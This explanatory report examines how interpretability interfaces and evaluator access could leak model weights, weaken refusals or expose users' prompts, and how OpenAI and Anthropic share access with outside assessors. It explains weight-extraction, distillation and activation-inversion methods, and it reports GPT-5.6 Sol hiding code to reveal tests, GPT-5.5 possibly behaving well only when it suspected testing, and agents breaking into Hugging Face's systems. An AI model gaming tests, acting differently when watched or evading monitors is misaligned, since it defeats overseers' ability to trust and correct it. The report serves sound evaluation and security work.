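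Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, discovered the same leak independently. Their measurements put the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at no more than about 4,650. They guessed the true width was 4,096, because widths are often powers of two and errors in the data would raise the estimate. OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the width they found, so their result can't confirm the guess.

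The last matrix holds only about 6.5% of the weights in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.5% in the 405B model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it. They also knew of no way to extend the attack to a second layer, because the argument about rank does not hold across the nonlinear functions between layers.

The team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), describes how the companies responded. The researchers notified the affected services in December 2023. Google changed its interface first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted requests that combined log-probabilities with logit bias, which made the attack much more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models weren't vulnerable. The attack combined two legitimate settings, and an interpretability interface would offer many more.

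### What activations and gradients would add

An interface that also returned *h* would reveal the width immediately and remove the uncertainty about *G*. Each run would give both *h* and *z*, and enough such pairs would determine *W* exactly. In the small example, if the first row of *W* is (*a*, *b*), the first two runs give 2*a* + *b* = 2 and 4*b* = 0, so the row is (1, 0).

Access to activations also weakens the protection that the nonlinear functions give to earlier layers. An outsider who sees only logits can't undo these functions, but one with access to activations could see the values before and after each function. Interventions can reveal weights too. In the "lie" example, changing neuron 394 by a known amount changes the MLP's output by that amount times *w₃₉₄*, a column of the model's weights. This reveals nothing new on NDIF, where the weights are already public, but the same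 edit on a closed model could disclose secret weights.

Gradients can reveal even more. In a linear model, *f(x) = w · x*, the gradient with respect to *x* is *w*, so one query reveals the whole model. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli et al., 2018) extends this to networks with one hidden layer. For a network with *m* hidden units and *d* inputs, its method needs on the order of *m* log *m* gradient queries, while ordinary queries require at least on the order of *md*. In one experiment, a copy of a network that recognises handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only the predicted digit.

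Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations of a model's decisions, including 13 on extraction. They point out that a service can keep all its weights secret and still return gradients that are almost as useful as the weights to someone copying the model. But the extraction studies tested attacks on models that classify images, tables or graphs, which are far simpler than a large language model. Carlini and colleagues list several reasons why the older methods don't scale, including attention, model size and users' inability to change text by tiny amounts. Interventions remove that last obstacle, because a user can change an activation by any amount. This does not show that copying an entire frontier model is practical.

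### Copying abilities instead of weights

Someone copying a model may not need its weights. In distillation, they train a second model, the student, to imitate the outputs of the first, the teacher. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, measured how much different outputs help. They made a teacher by training a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights on school maths problems, which raised its score from 4.0% to 44.6%. They used copies of the model from before this training as students.

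| What the student learned from | Share of the improvement it gained | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's highest logits on the problems | 12% | 9% |
| All the teacher's logits on the problems | 56% | 27% |
| The teacher's written solutions | 96% | 43% |

With full logits, the student's predictions became almost identical to the teacher's by the usual statistical measure, but the student gained only about half the skill. The written solutions probably helped more because they contained the reasoning steps. The logits covered only the text of the problems, so an interface that returned logits for the written solutions too might transfer more of the skill.

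These results suggest that hiding logits gives limited protection if users can collect the model's answers. However, they come from a very small model, and the students started from the same base model as the teacher, an advantage that someone copying a closed model wouldn't have. Logits can also make copying more efficient. *Caliber* (2026), which proposes a defence against extraction, explains that a full set of logits shows how the model ranks the alternatives it didn't choose, so the student needs fewer examples than it would with the chosen answers alone.

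Recent theory gives another reason for caution about logits. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) arranged logits in tables by prompt and possible response, and found that the tables have low approximate rank for many modern models. They could generate a response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), the same team proved that an algorithm can learn any model with this property from its logits, with work that grows at a manageable rate as the problem gets larger. Copying a frontier model this way could still be too expensive.

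### Do interventions make a model more dangerous?

Models learn during training to refuse harmful requests. Like all model behaviour, refusal depends on activations, so changing them can weaken it. The change lasts for only one run, but the text from that run can still be harmful.

Whether this matters depends on what the user could have done anyway. Oksuz and colleagues recommend comparing the same attacker with and without the extra information, and their formula works for interventions as well:

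*added risk = M(with the interface) − M(without it)*

Here *M* measures the attack's success, and everything else stays the same, including the attacker's knowledge and number of queries. For refusals, *M* could be the share of dangerous tasks on which the model gives useful help. A good experiment would compare prompting, fine-tuning and interventions on the same model and tasks, with equal effort for each.

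*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which tampering with a model's internals uncovered dangerous abilities or misaligned behaviour that prompting had missed completely. This is indirect evidence that interventions can sometimes bring out behaviour that prompts don't. But the paper is a review that groups interventions with other kinds of tampering, and finding an ability in a test doesn't show that interventions would help someone cause harm.

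Someone who can fine-tune a model without restrictions probably gains little from intervening on its internals. Casper and colleagues noted that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, and the change then applies to every later prompt. Neither method helps an attacker much if the model lacks the dangerous knowledge.

### Open-weight models and the argument about free hosting

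For an open-weight model, the interface adds no risk of copying, and people with suitable hardware can already weaken the model's refusals in private. They would have good reason to do that instead of using the interface, because its operator can record requests and close accounts.

The best argument against free hosting is that it can enable misuse by people who don't have the hardware to run a model. Anyone can download the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, but most people who do can't run it, because it needs at least 11 GPUs of the usual size. A service like NDIF offers the model at no charge. This can make research possible for someone who couldn't otherwise afford it, as it may have done for Luikham, and it can do the same for misuse.

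The added risk depends on which model the operator hosts. It is minimal for an 8B model, which fits on one GPU. A 70B model fits on two, which a determined person could rent. The 405B model is harder to run, but the added risk depends on how much more harm someone could do with it than with the best model they could afford to run themselves. Someone who could write the necessary NNsight code could probably also modify a smaller model, so the added risk is probably small, though not zero, for the models NDIF has listed. It would grow if a service offered free interventions on an open-weight model with much more dangerous abilities than anything that runs on two GPUs.

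Operators should therefore assess each large model before hosting it, even if it is already public. They could, for instance, let anyone intervene on small models but require an application for the largest.

### Why closed models are different

Outsiders can't download a closed model, so the interface's risks should be compared with those of the access they already have. Through an ordinary chatbot, they can try to get around the model's refusals with prompts and collect its answers to train another model, which is called distillation. An interface to the model's internals would add ways to recover its weights and change its behaviour.

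The added risk is smaller if the developer already offers fine-tuning, although a developer may screen the training data. It can also be small for evaluators who have the "helpful-only" versions that Charnock and colleagues describe. These versions haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests, so evaluators don't need interventions to weaken refusals. The developer might then focus on protecting the weights, since it already trusts the evaluator with the model's dangerous answers.

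### What each limit would cost auditors

Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list outside access and preventing model theft as separate unsolved problems, and they warn that broad access may conflict with security. The conflict is clearest where a specific restriction would rule out particular audit methods.

| Limit | Risk it reduces | Audit work it would prevent |
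|---|---|---|
| Return only the highest few log-probabilities | Copying the last matrix, distillation from full logits | Diff mining, and patching tests that measure less likely tokens |
| Return results from approved probes and SAEs instead of raw activations | Working out weights layer by layer | Training new probes or SAEs, comparing saved vectors |
| Return no gradients | Extraction from gradients, attacks calculated from them | Gradient-based search for inputs, fast estimates of patching results |
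| Allow only a fixed list of interventions | Weakening refusals, working out weights from edits | Steering with the auditor's own directions, experiments the operator didn't foresee |
| Cap the number of runs or the amount of data returned | Large-scale copying | Patching every layer and token, large searches for revealing prompts |
| Filter the output text | Harmful answers | Tests of what the model can do without safeguards |

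An operator can reduce some of these drawbacks by doing more of the analysis on the server. For the Louvre experiment, it could return only the difference between the two logits. It could also train a probe on examples supplied by the auditor and return only the probe's scores. A fixed list of operations could let users patch activations from one of their prompts into another without letting them write arbitrary vectors. The operator would still have to test whether the permitted operations weaken refusals.

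Coarser outputs can still reveal information that matters. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images. The highest few logits contained information about the image that was unrelated to the question. In some cases, they revealed as much as direct projections of the residual stream. Operators therefore need to test what a reduced output reveals rather than assume it is safe.

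Caps have to limit the right quantity. If an interface returned full logits at every position, 17 texts of 1,000 tokens would supply enough vectors to reveal a width of 16,384. A cap on runs low enough to hide the width would stop an ordinary experiment such as patching every layer at each of 22 tokens in Llama 3.1 405B, which takes 126 × 22 = 2,772 runs.

Limiting the data returned would interfere less with audits. If each of the 2,772 runs returned one 2-byte logit difference, the total would be under 6 KB. A 1 GB cap on activations would still let a user download about 30,000 residual-stream vectors, enough for many probes. The model's weights take up 810 GB, so the cap would prevent a single user from copying the whole model exactly. It wouldn't prevent the theft of one matrix, and it would do little against distillation from text, which takes up very little space. Users could also get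 around it with several accounts.

Operators could instead try to detect copying, but *Caliber* warns that heavy legitimate use can look the same. It proposes altering the outputs sent to flagged accounts by a controlled amount. An auditor who sends thousands of similar prompts could easily trigger this and unknowingly publish false results. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) proposes transforming the logits to make distillation harder while preserving accuracy on the model's tasks. This could also mislead auditors, because the logits they measured would no longer be the model's own. Openly refusing a request is better for research than returning altered numbers, because an auditor can at least report the refusal.

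Some leaks are useful to auditors. According to Finlayson and colleagues, the set of logits a model can produce serves as its signature. Changing a hidden prompt changes the logits, but they still fit the signature, whereas retraining the whole model normally changes the signature itself. In a test with versions of a small Pythia model saved during training, an output fitted only the version that had produced it. This could help evaluators who worry that a model has changed during an evaluation. Finlayson and colleagues think this benefit outweighs the harm of revealing the model's width, which seems right, but it doesn't justify returning activations without limits.

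Output filters are more robust against interventions than trained refusals because they run outside the model. But a filter that checks only the text would be incomplete if the interface also returned logits, since a user can reconstruct text from the highest logit at each position. Filters also conflict with tests for dangerous abilities. Charnock and colleagues note that safeguards can hide a model's full capabilities, so an evaluator may need them switched off. The developer must then rely on controlling who uses the interface.

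## How do operators admit users and protect them from one another?

Public platforms control access, but mostly loosely. Everyone who registers with NDIF gets a free API key, a kind of password that the researcher's script sends with each request. According to NDIF's *Get Started*, all hosted models are open for public use. The page doesn't mention NDIF's rule that its publicly funded machines are for people with a US affiliation or collaborator. lmprobe's *Remote Execution*, part of the manual for a separate tool that trains probes, states the rule more strictly, warning that NDIF admits only US-based users.

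The eDIF pilot was much more selective. Heithoff and colleagues judged applicants' expertise and plans, looked for a European affiliation, and then helped each participant set up an access token. Neuronpedia offers the public free tools that need no set-up.

| | NDIF | eDIF pilot | Neuronpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Registration, with a US link for the publicly funded machines | Application, 16 of 29 accepted | Open to the public |
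| What users run | Their own experiments | Their own experiments | Functions that the site provides |
| Limits on use | No quota or list of permitted uses in *Get Started* | A first-come, first-served queue, with no quota reported | Some, such as 64 tokens per prompt for graphs of Qwen3-4B in August 2025 |
| Records kept | No storage period in *Get Started* | Load figures, logs and result files, with no deletion date reported | Results of steering and searches by inference, but not one-time feature tests |

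Neuronpedia can admit anyone because visitors only supply inputs to code that the operator wrote. NDIF is almost as open, although its users supply their own code. An API key lets NDIF trace a request to an account and block that account, but it doesn't show who the user is or what they intend to do.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe one way to restrict access to particular models. Before NNsight can send a request, it has to fetch the model's configuration from Hugging Face, where the model's developer decides who may download it. Because this check happens on the researcher's laptop, someone who altered NNsight or found the configuration elsewhere could get around it unless NDIF's server also checked.

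### What a server can check before it runs an experiment

In NDIF's 2024 design, a request was a list of tensor operations (calculations on arrays of numbers), called an intervention graph. NNsight supported 217 basic operations. Before running a request, a server can reject unknown operations, calculate the size of every array, and refuse the request if it would use too much memory. For example, multiplying a column of a million numbers by a row of a million numbers is an ordinary operation, but the result would take up 2 TB at 2 bytes a number. The graph also contains no loops, so it always finishes running.

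In NNsight 0.5.16, requests contain the source code of the researcher's functions, packed with a tool called cloudpickle (Fiotto-Kaufman, 2026). Researchers can also send modules they wrote themselves. The previous version sent compiled code. Sending source code lets a laptop and a server use different versions of Python, and it makes requests easier for a human reviewer to read.

No checker can predict what an arbitrary Python program will do without running it. The program might read files, open a network connection or never stop. It can also assemble the name of a forbidden function from harmless-looking pieces while it runs.

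Even unpacking the request is risky. Cloudpickle builds on Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions that run as soon as the server loads the data, so a check after loading comes too late. Fugue's *RPC Security Guide*, written for a tool that spreads Python work over many machines, treats this risk as acceptable because the system's purpose is to run users' code. The guide limits the risk by accepting pickled data only from trusted machines in the same cluster. NDIF can't use that safeguard because its requests come from the laptops of anyone who registers.

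The Software Sustainability Institute, a British organisation that supports research software, has surveyed ways to stop submitted Python from harming a server or other people's jobs. Restricted Python allows only a subset of the language, which the operator chooses. A sandbox limits what running code can reach. Restricting the language wouldn't be enough for NDIF, because PyTorch has its own functions for reading and writing files. The operator would also have to review PyTorch's functions, and blocking any of them may prevent some experiments.

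### What NDIF documents now

The safeguards in the 2024 paper were for a system that accepted graphs, so they may not describe the present one. NDIF's newer public documents confirm only a few protections. According to NNsight's guide, the server validates the API key before it queues a request. Both an older and a newer README for NDIF's server code describe services running in Docker containers, which separate programs from the rest of the machine. The newer one adds that NDIF's team manages the live service's settings separately, so the public code can't show exactly how that service is configured.

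Neither README describes a check on users' code or separate permissions for different users, though NDIF may have them. An automated reviewer found no security problems in the January 2026 change to NNsight, but it was reviewing software on the researcher's side, so its finding doesn't show whether NDIF has these protections.

Containers protect users from one another only if each experiment runs in its own. NNsight runs the researcher's code in a thread alongside the model, and threads in the same program share memory. If NDIF's server does the same, malicious code could access the model's weights and anything else in that program's memory without leaving the container.

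A safer design would run each experiment in a separate process with no network access and with limits on time and memory. The process would receive only the requested activations and could not access the weights. Copying one residual-stream vector within a machine takes almost no time, even for Llama 3.1 405B. An experiment that changed every layer at every token would slow down more, because the model would have to pause for the separate process at each change.

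Researchers have to trust the server too. In the version Fiotto-Kaufman documents, the server can send a function back to a researcher's laptop, which runs it and returns the result. This lets experiments run partly on the laptop and partly on the server. But an intruder who took over the server might be able to use the same route to run code on users' computers.

### How one user could affect another

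A user who means to change the activation of neuron 394 might accidentally overwrite its column in the shared weights. The next person to run the "lie" experiment could then get a different answer and no error message. Giving users a copy of the weights, as NDIF did in 2024, prevents this. An operator can also make the weights read-only, or compare them with a stored checksum between requests.

Some accidents are easier to notice because they interrupt everyone using the model. On eDIF, access to shared weights occasionally crashed models that the software had spread over several GPUs. An experiment that fills the GPU's memory also interrupts everyone. A memory limit for each request would prevent that, but the crashes need a fix in the software that splits the model.

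If a server processes several users' prompts in one batch, one user's data can leak to another. NNsight has an instruction that applies to a whole batch, which a researcher might use to save the logits for all her prompts at once. In a shared batch, it could also return other users' logits. By default, NNsight also lets the code for one prompt use variables from the code for another, which is convenient within one experiment but would leak data between users. The server would have to keep each user's variables separate and limit whole-batch instructions to that user's rows. Running requests one at a time, as NDIF did in 2024, avoids both problems but makes the queue slower.

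One user can delay everyone else in a queue without breaking any rule. Suppose a script sends 704 one-second patching requests to eDIF. On a first-come, first-served server, anyone who arrives just afterwards waits almost 12 minutes. If the server took one request from each user in turn, the wait would be about a second.

Mistakes can also hold up a queue. According to NNsight's guide, code that accesses layers in the wrong order can deadlock, meaning it waits for something that will never arrive. A time limit ends a deadlock, but it would also end a legitimate training session, so long jobs need their own queue.

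Finished results can also expose users to one another, because they stay in shared storage until the user's laptop downloads them. If the storage doesn't check the user's key, anyone with the download address can read them. Checking the key and deleting the file after the download would remove most of this risk.

Prompts can also end up in logs, where they are easier to overlook. NNsight returns an experiment's printed output to the researcher as log messages, so a line of code that prints the prompt also puts it in the log. If the operator archives these messages, the prompt may still be there long after the results are gone. eDIF collected its logs in Loki, which indexes labels but not the full text of messages, so a prompt is harder to find by searching but is still stored.

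### Recovering a prompt from its activations

Text can often be reconstructed from the activations it produced, which is called activation inversion. An operator that deletes prompts but keeps these arrays of numbers may therefore still expose what users wrote.

This is easiest before the first layer, where every token has its own fixed vector and a simple search identifies it. After several layers, the vector at each position also depends on the tokens before it, but never on the ones after it. Someone who has the same open-weight model, and the saved vectors for every position after one layer, can therefore recover the text from left to right:

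1. Run every token in the vocabulary through the model up to that layer, and keep the one whose vector matches the saved vector at the first position.
2. Put that token first, try every token in second place, and compare the results with the second saved vector.
3. Continue in the same way to the end of the text.

Llama 3.1 8B has 128,256 tokens, so a 20-token prompt takes at most

20 × 128,256 ≈ 2.6 million tests

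At 10,000 tests a second, the search would take a little over four minutes. Without the saved vectors to confirm each token, there would be 128,256²⁰, or about 10¹⁰², possible texts to try.

The method works only if the attacker has the right weights and knows which layer the vectors came from. Different tokens must also give vectors that differ by more than the rounding errors between two machines. An intervention in an earlier layer would spoil the match unless the attacker knew what it was.

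If the researcher saved only the vector at the last token, the attacker can't confirm the text one token at a time. They would have to search over whole texts or train another model to guess the text. The vector may not preserve the exact wording, even though its 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits are enough to specify a long text at about 17 bits per token.

Three studies from 2026 suggest that an attacker can learn something about the input under weaker conditions. Cárdenas Piepereit translated activations between models and found that they could still often be matched to the right question, although an attacker would need a list of likely questions. Fedzechkina and colleagues found a leak in the highest few logits, which an attacker could exploit without any activations. An attacker could also use the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to get a description of what a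 text was about, even if it didn't reproduce the wording.

Keeping a model closed gives its users some protection, because an attacker can't run the tests on their own hardware. But an attacker with an account on the same hosted interface could test candidate tokens through it, or collect pairs of texts and activations to train an inversion model. Millions of similar requests would be conspicuous, though, and a cap on requests would slow the attack.

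Operators should therefore handle stored activations like the text itself, with the same access rules, encryption and deletion date, and researchers should do the same with the files they download. Publishing the Colosseum vector does no harm because the prompt is already public, but publishing every vector from a thousand patient records could be almost the same as publishing the records. A researcher with confidential text should find out how long a service keeps data before sending it anything, or use a downloaded model instead.

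### Sending the analysis to the data

An auditor sometimes needs to study material that its owner won't hand over, such as a closed model's activations on real conversations. Remote-analysis systems let the auditor send a program to the owner and get back only the results the owner approves. OpenMined, a non-profit, has run pilots of this approach.

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a closed model's activations reveal a user's gender. The owner gives her invented data in the same format as the real data, so she can write and test a program that trains a probe and measures its accuracy. The owner's staff read the program, run it on the real activations, and check the output before sending her one number, the probe's accuracy. She can thus train a new probe, which she couldn't do through an interface that offered only the operator's own probes.

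Even if the data's owner approves each result separately, an auditor can combine results to learn private information. Suppose she asks how many of 1,000 conversations mention an illness and gets 300. If she then asks about all but one of them and gets 299, she knows that the omitted conversation mentions an illness. To prevent this, the owner has to keep track of earlier answers or add a little random noise to each answer, which makes it less precise.

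The owner also has to trust that the program doesn't hide secrets in its output. A dishonest auditor could encode a few of the model's weights in the last digits of the accuracy score. Rounding greatly limits how much the score can leak. A score between 0 and 1, rounded to two decimals, has 101 possible values, so it can carry less than 7 bits.

The auditor can't see what the owner ran, so the owner could change her program, leave out embarrassing conversations or use a different model. Charnock and colleagues mention two technologies that could allow deeper access without exposing sensitive information. One is the secure enclave, a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't normally read or change. The enclave can produce a signed record of which program it ran and on which files. The other is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets the owner prove that a calculation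 gave a certain result without revealing the inputs.

Hardware enclaves and proofs that a program ran correctly would reduce how much the operator and the auditor have to trust each other. The auditor would still have to trust the maker of the enclave's hardware and would need separate evidence that the files were the right ones. A proof that a program ran correctly on some model doesn't show that customers use the same model.

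Both technologies are also burdensome to use. Charnock and colleagues think privacy-preserving tools will probably have to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale. Secure enclaves, for instance, require all parties to be online at the same time. Companies also need experienced staff to set up the safeguards, and may not have them. The owner's staff can instead review each program without the new technology, but the auditor then has to wait for a reviewer every time she changes her experiment.

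## What access do outside evaluators get to closed frontier models?

Developers of closed models usually handle the problem of trust by choosing a few outside evaluators and negotiating a contract with each one that sets what it may see and publish. Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely learns the terms.

Until recently, most of these evaluations took place shortly before a model's release. The nonprofit METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, is typical.

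### Testing GPT-5.6 Sol before its release

OpenAI gave METR an interface to the finished model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. The interface returned the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. METR also received a guide to running the model with OpenAI's coding software and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR's list of what OpenAI provided includes no activations, logits, gradients or fine-tuning, so this was black-box access with some information about the developer's practices.

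METR learned a lot from text alone. It gives models software tasks and estimates a time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do a task that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. The model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts the attempts in which it cheated.

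| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Access to activations wouldn't have helped much, because METR had already found the cheating and only had to decide how to score it. But METR also worries that a later model could look better behaved because it has learned to evade its developer's monitoring. It writes that ordinary pre-release testing can't rule this out, because doing so would take deep access to internal systems. "Internal systems" here seems to mean the company's monitoring and its records of internal use at least as much as the model's activations.

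OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that METR and Apollo Research have been able to read raw reasoning since GPT-5. Apollo used this access to test whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag. It led the model to believe that high scores might cause OpenAI to remove the tested ability or block the release, and the model still scored at least 99.6% on all three tests. But in 52% of these samples, the model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control samples. The model may therefore have answered honestly because it thought someone was checking. An evaluator who could intervene on activations might try to suppress whatever represents "this is a test" and see whether the scores fall, which Apollo couldn't do with text.

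METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. The two informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions or tone. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

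### Three proposed levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a common scale for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Each level combines what evaluators can do with the model and what the developer tells them about it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
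| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A large jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the result |

On this scale, access to a model's raw reasoning and to versions that don't refuse requests still counts as black-box access. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore close to AL1, although METR received more than minimal information through the questionnaire.

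The levels work less well for an evaluator who can read a company's internal documents but not the model's activations. Such an evaluator would have AL3 information but AL1 access to the model. Charnock and colleagues' underlying taxonomy treats information and model access separately, and evaluators could describe their access more clearly by reporting both.

Their taxonomy also classifies access by how long it lasts. Some evaluators get no access before release, some get less than a week, and some get more than 20 working days. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even full access to activations may be of limited use in a week, because training SAEs can take too long, as the team in the sandbagging game found.

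An evaluator with a small computing budget could also underestimate a model's abilities, even with full access to its internals. In a UK AI Security Institute test that OpenAI describes, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved a model's performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher budget.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify. Their four "AI Assurance Levels" cover the whole company, including its security and internal use of models. They place the best current practice at level 1 and recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. They want access to a model's internals to increase with the level of assurance.

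### METR's arrangement with Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access to some of its internal systems. Anthropic and METR had worked together on several smaller projects before they made an arrangement like this. For a review in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work, a draft of its staff's critique of that report, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

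The arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 goes much further. According to the Reuters report on CNA, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question these in public without revealing what it had to leave out. Anthropic is developing three tiers of rights for evaluators, and other evaluators have weaker rights than METR.

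| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Known example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can publicly object | None named |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and Anthropic may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards. Anthropic is also at an early stage of a partnership with Faculty, an AI company owned by Accenture, and is in talks with Hugging Face.

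Within three weeks of the announcement, METR published reviews of two other chapters of the August report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and the other on the risks of automated AI research. Reviewing a company's argument about risk requires documents and conversations with staff, which an interface to the model can't provide.

### Can METR read Claude's activations?

It is unclear from the reported terms whether METR's access includes model internals. Anthropic's researchers use interpretability tools in their own audits, so access equivalent to the risk teams' could include those tools or their results. But METR isn't allowed to learn the model's architecture, and raw activations from every layer would reveal the model's width and number of layers.

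Unrestricted access to raw activations is therefore hard to reconcile with the exclusion. Anthropic could still let METR work with internals through a tool that returns only the results of approved probes and SAEs. METR could use it to look for leads, but not to check how well the SAEs reconstruct the activations.

Either company could settle the question by publishing a list of the operations METR may run, which would not reveal anything secret. The list would need to distinguish between reading activations, changing them and seeing results that Anthropic's staff had already computed.

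### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. According to its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors receive some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use. These include model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with staff.

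A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Access to a checkpoint can mean receiving the file, reading activations while it runs, or only sending it prompts. The published details suggest that evaluators could only send prompts in at least two of the four cases, METR's and Apollo's.

| Assessor | Duration | Main task | Publication | Access to internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
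| Apollo Research | Four months | Look for attempts by models to undermine the controls on them | Two reports, with possible redactions | None listed |
| METR | Unclear | Look for misbehaviour in one large training run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | None listed |
| Transluce | Six weeks | Assess OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | None listed |
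| Goodfire | Unclear | Monitor and debug training runs | Some findings as the work progresses | Yes |

**Apollo.** In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the group announces that six of its staff will work within OpenAI. They will assess whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists relevant code and datasets, reinforcement-learning runs with the available reasoning and rewards, and the ability to query intermediate checkpoints. (Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for successful attempts.)

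These materials are well suited to the question about training. If the reward went up whenever a model hid an error, Apollo could see that in the records without examining activations. The question about reasoning is harder to answer from text. Apollo can check whether monitors catch the subversive plans that models write down, but neither the monitor nor Apollo could detect a plan that never appears in the written reasoning. Researchers could at least use probes or interventions to look for one.

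OpenAI chose its largest reinforcement-learning run to date for METR to assess. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can sample text from checkpoints, read records of the model's attempts at tasks, and see what OpenAI's monitors flagged. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these terms in his newsletter, thezvi, along with OpenAI's admission that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. A further assessment of the monitors themselves still needs an agreement on scope. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring over three weeks.

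**Transluce** will judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and broad enough. It gets access to selected public and unreleased models, the tests and their results, and the documents OpenAI uses to argue that a model is safe. The two organisations plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and information about how test results affect release decisions. Transluce built Monitor, a tool for inspecting neurons, but its announced work at OpenAI doesn't include inspecting them.

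**Goodfire** is the only one of the four whose announced work clearly includes internals. Its interpretability researchers will use the company's platform inside OpenAI to analyse what a model computes during training. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* that the researchers will have access to internal signals from the training process. The aim is to find known risks and odd behaviour that ordinary monitoring might miss.

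But Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve the models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI had explored buying the company for more than $5 billion earlier in the year, according to a report by The Information relayed by IT之家. These ties don't mean that Goodfire's results will be wrong, but they do make the assessor with the deepest known view of OpenAI's models a supplier to the industry as well. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose such financial ties.

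The other three may still learn things that an interface to activations couldn't show them. In the game where auditors looked for a hidden objective, searching the training data was one of the keys to success. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports another example from John Steidley of Palisade Research. If a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, outsiders can't tell whether it was trained to pass that test unless they see the training data.

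### Less than an employee would get

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. In September, just after Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". Many safety researchers thought the November agreements fell well short of that promise.

Their main complaint is about access to employees and internal messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack. She also thinks only two of the four assessors are really allowed to talk to staff. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before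 having a substantive conversation.

Talking to employees matters because they know which questions to ask. An assessor with perfect access to one training run might never hear that the worrying behaviour happened in another. Von Arx similarly says that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

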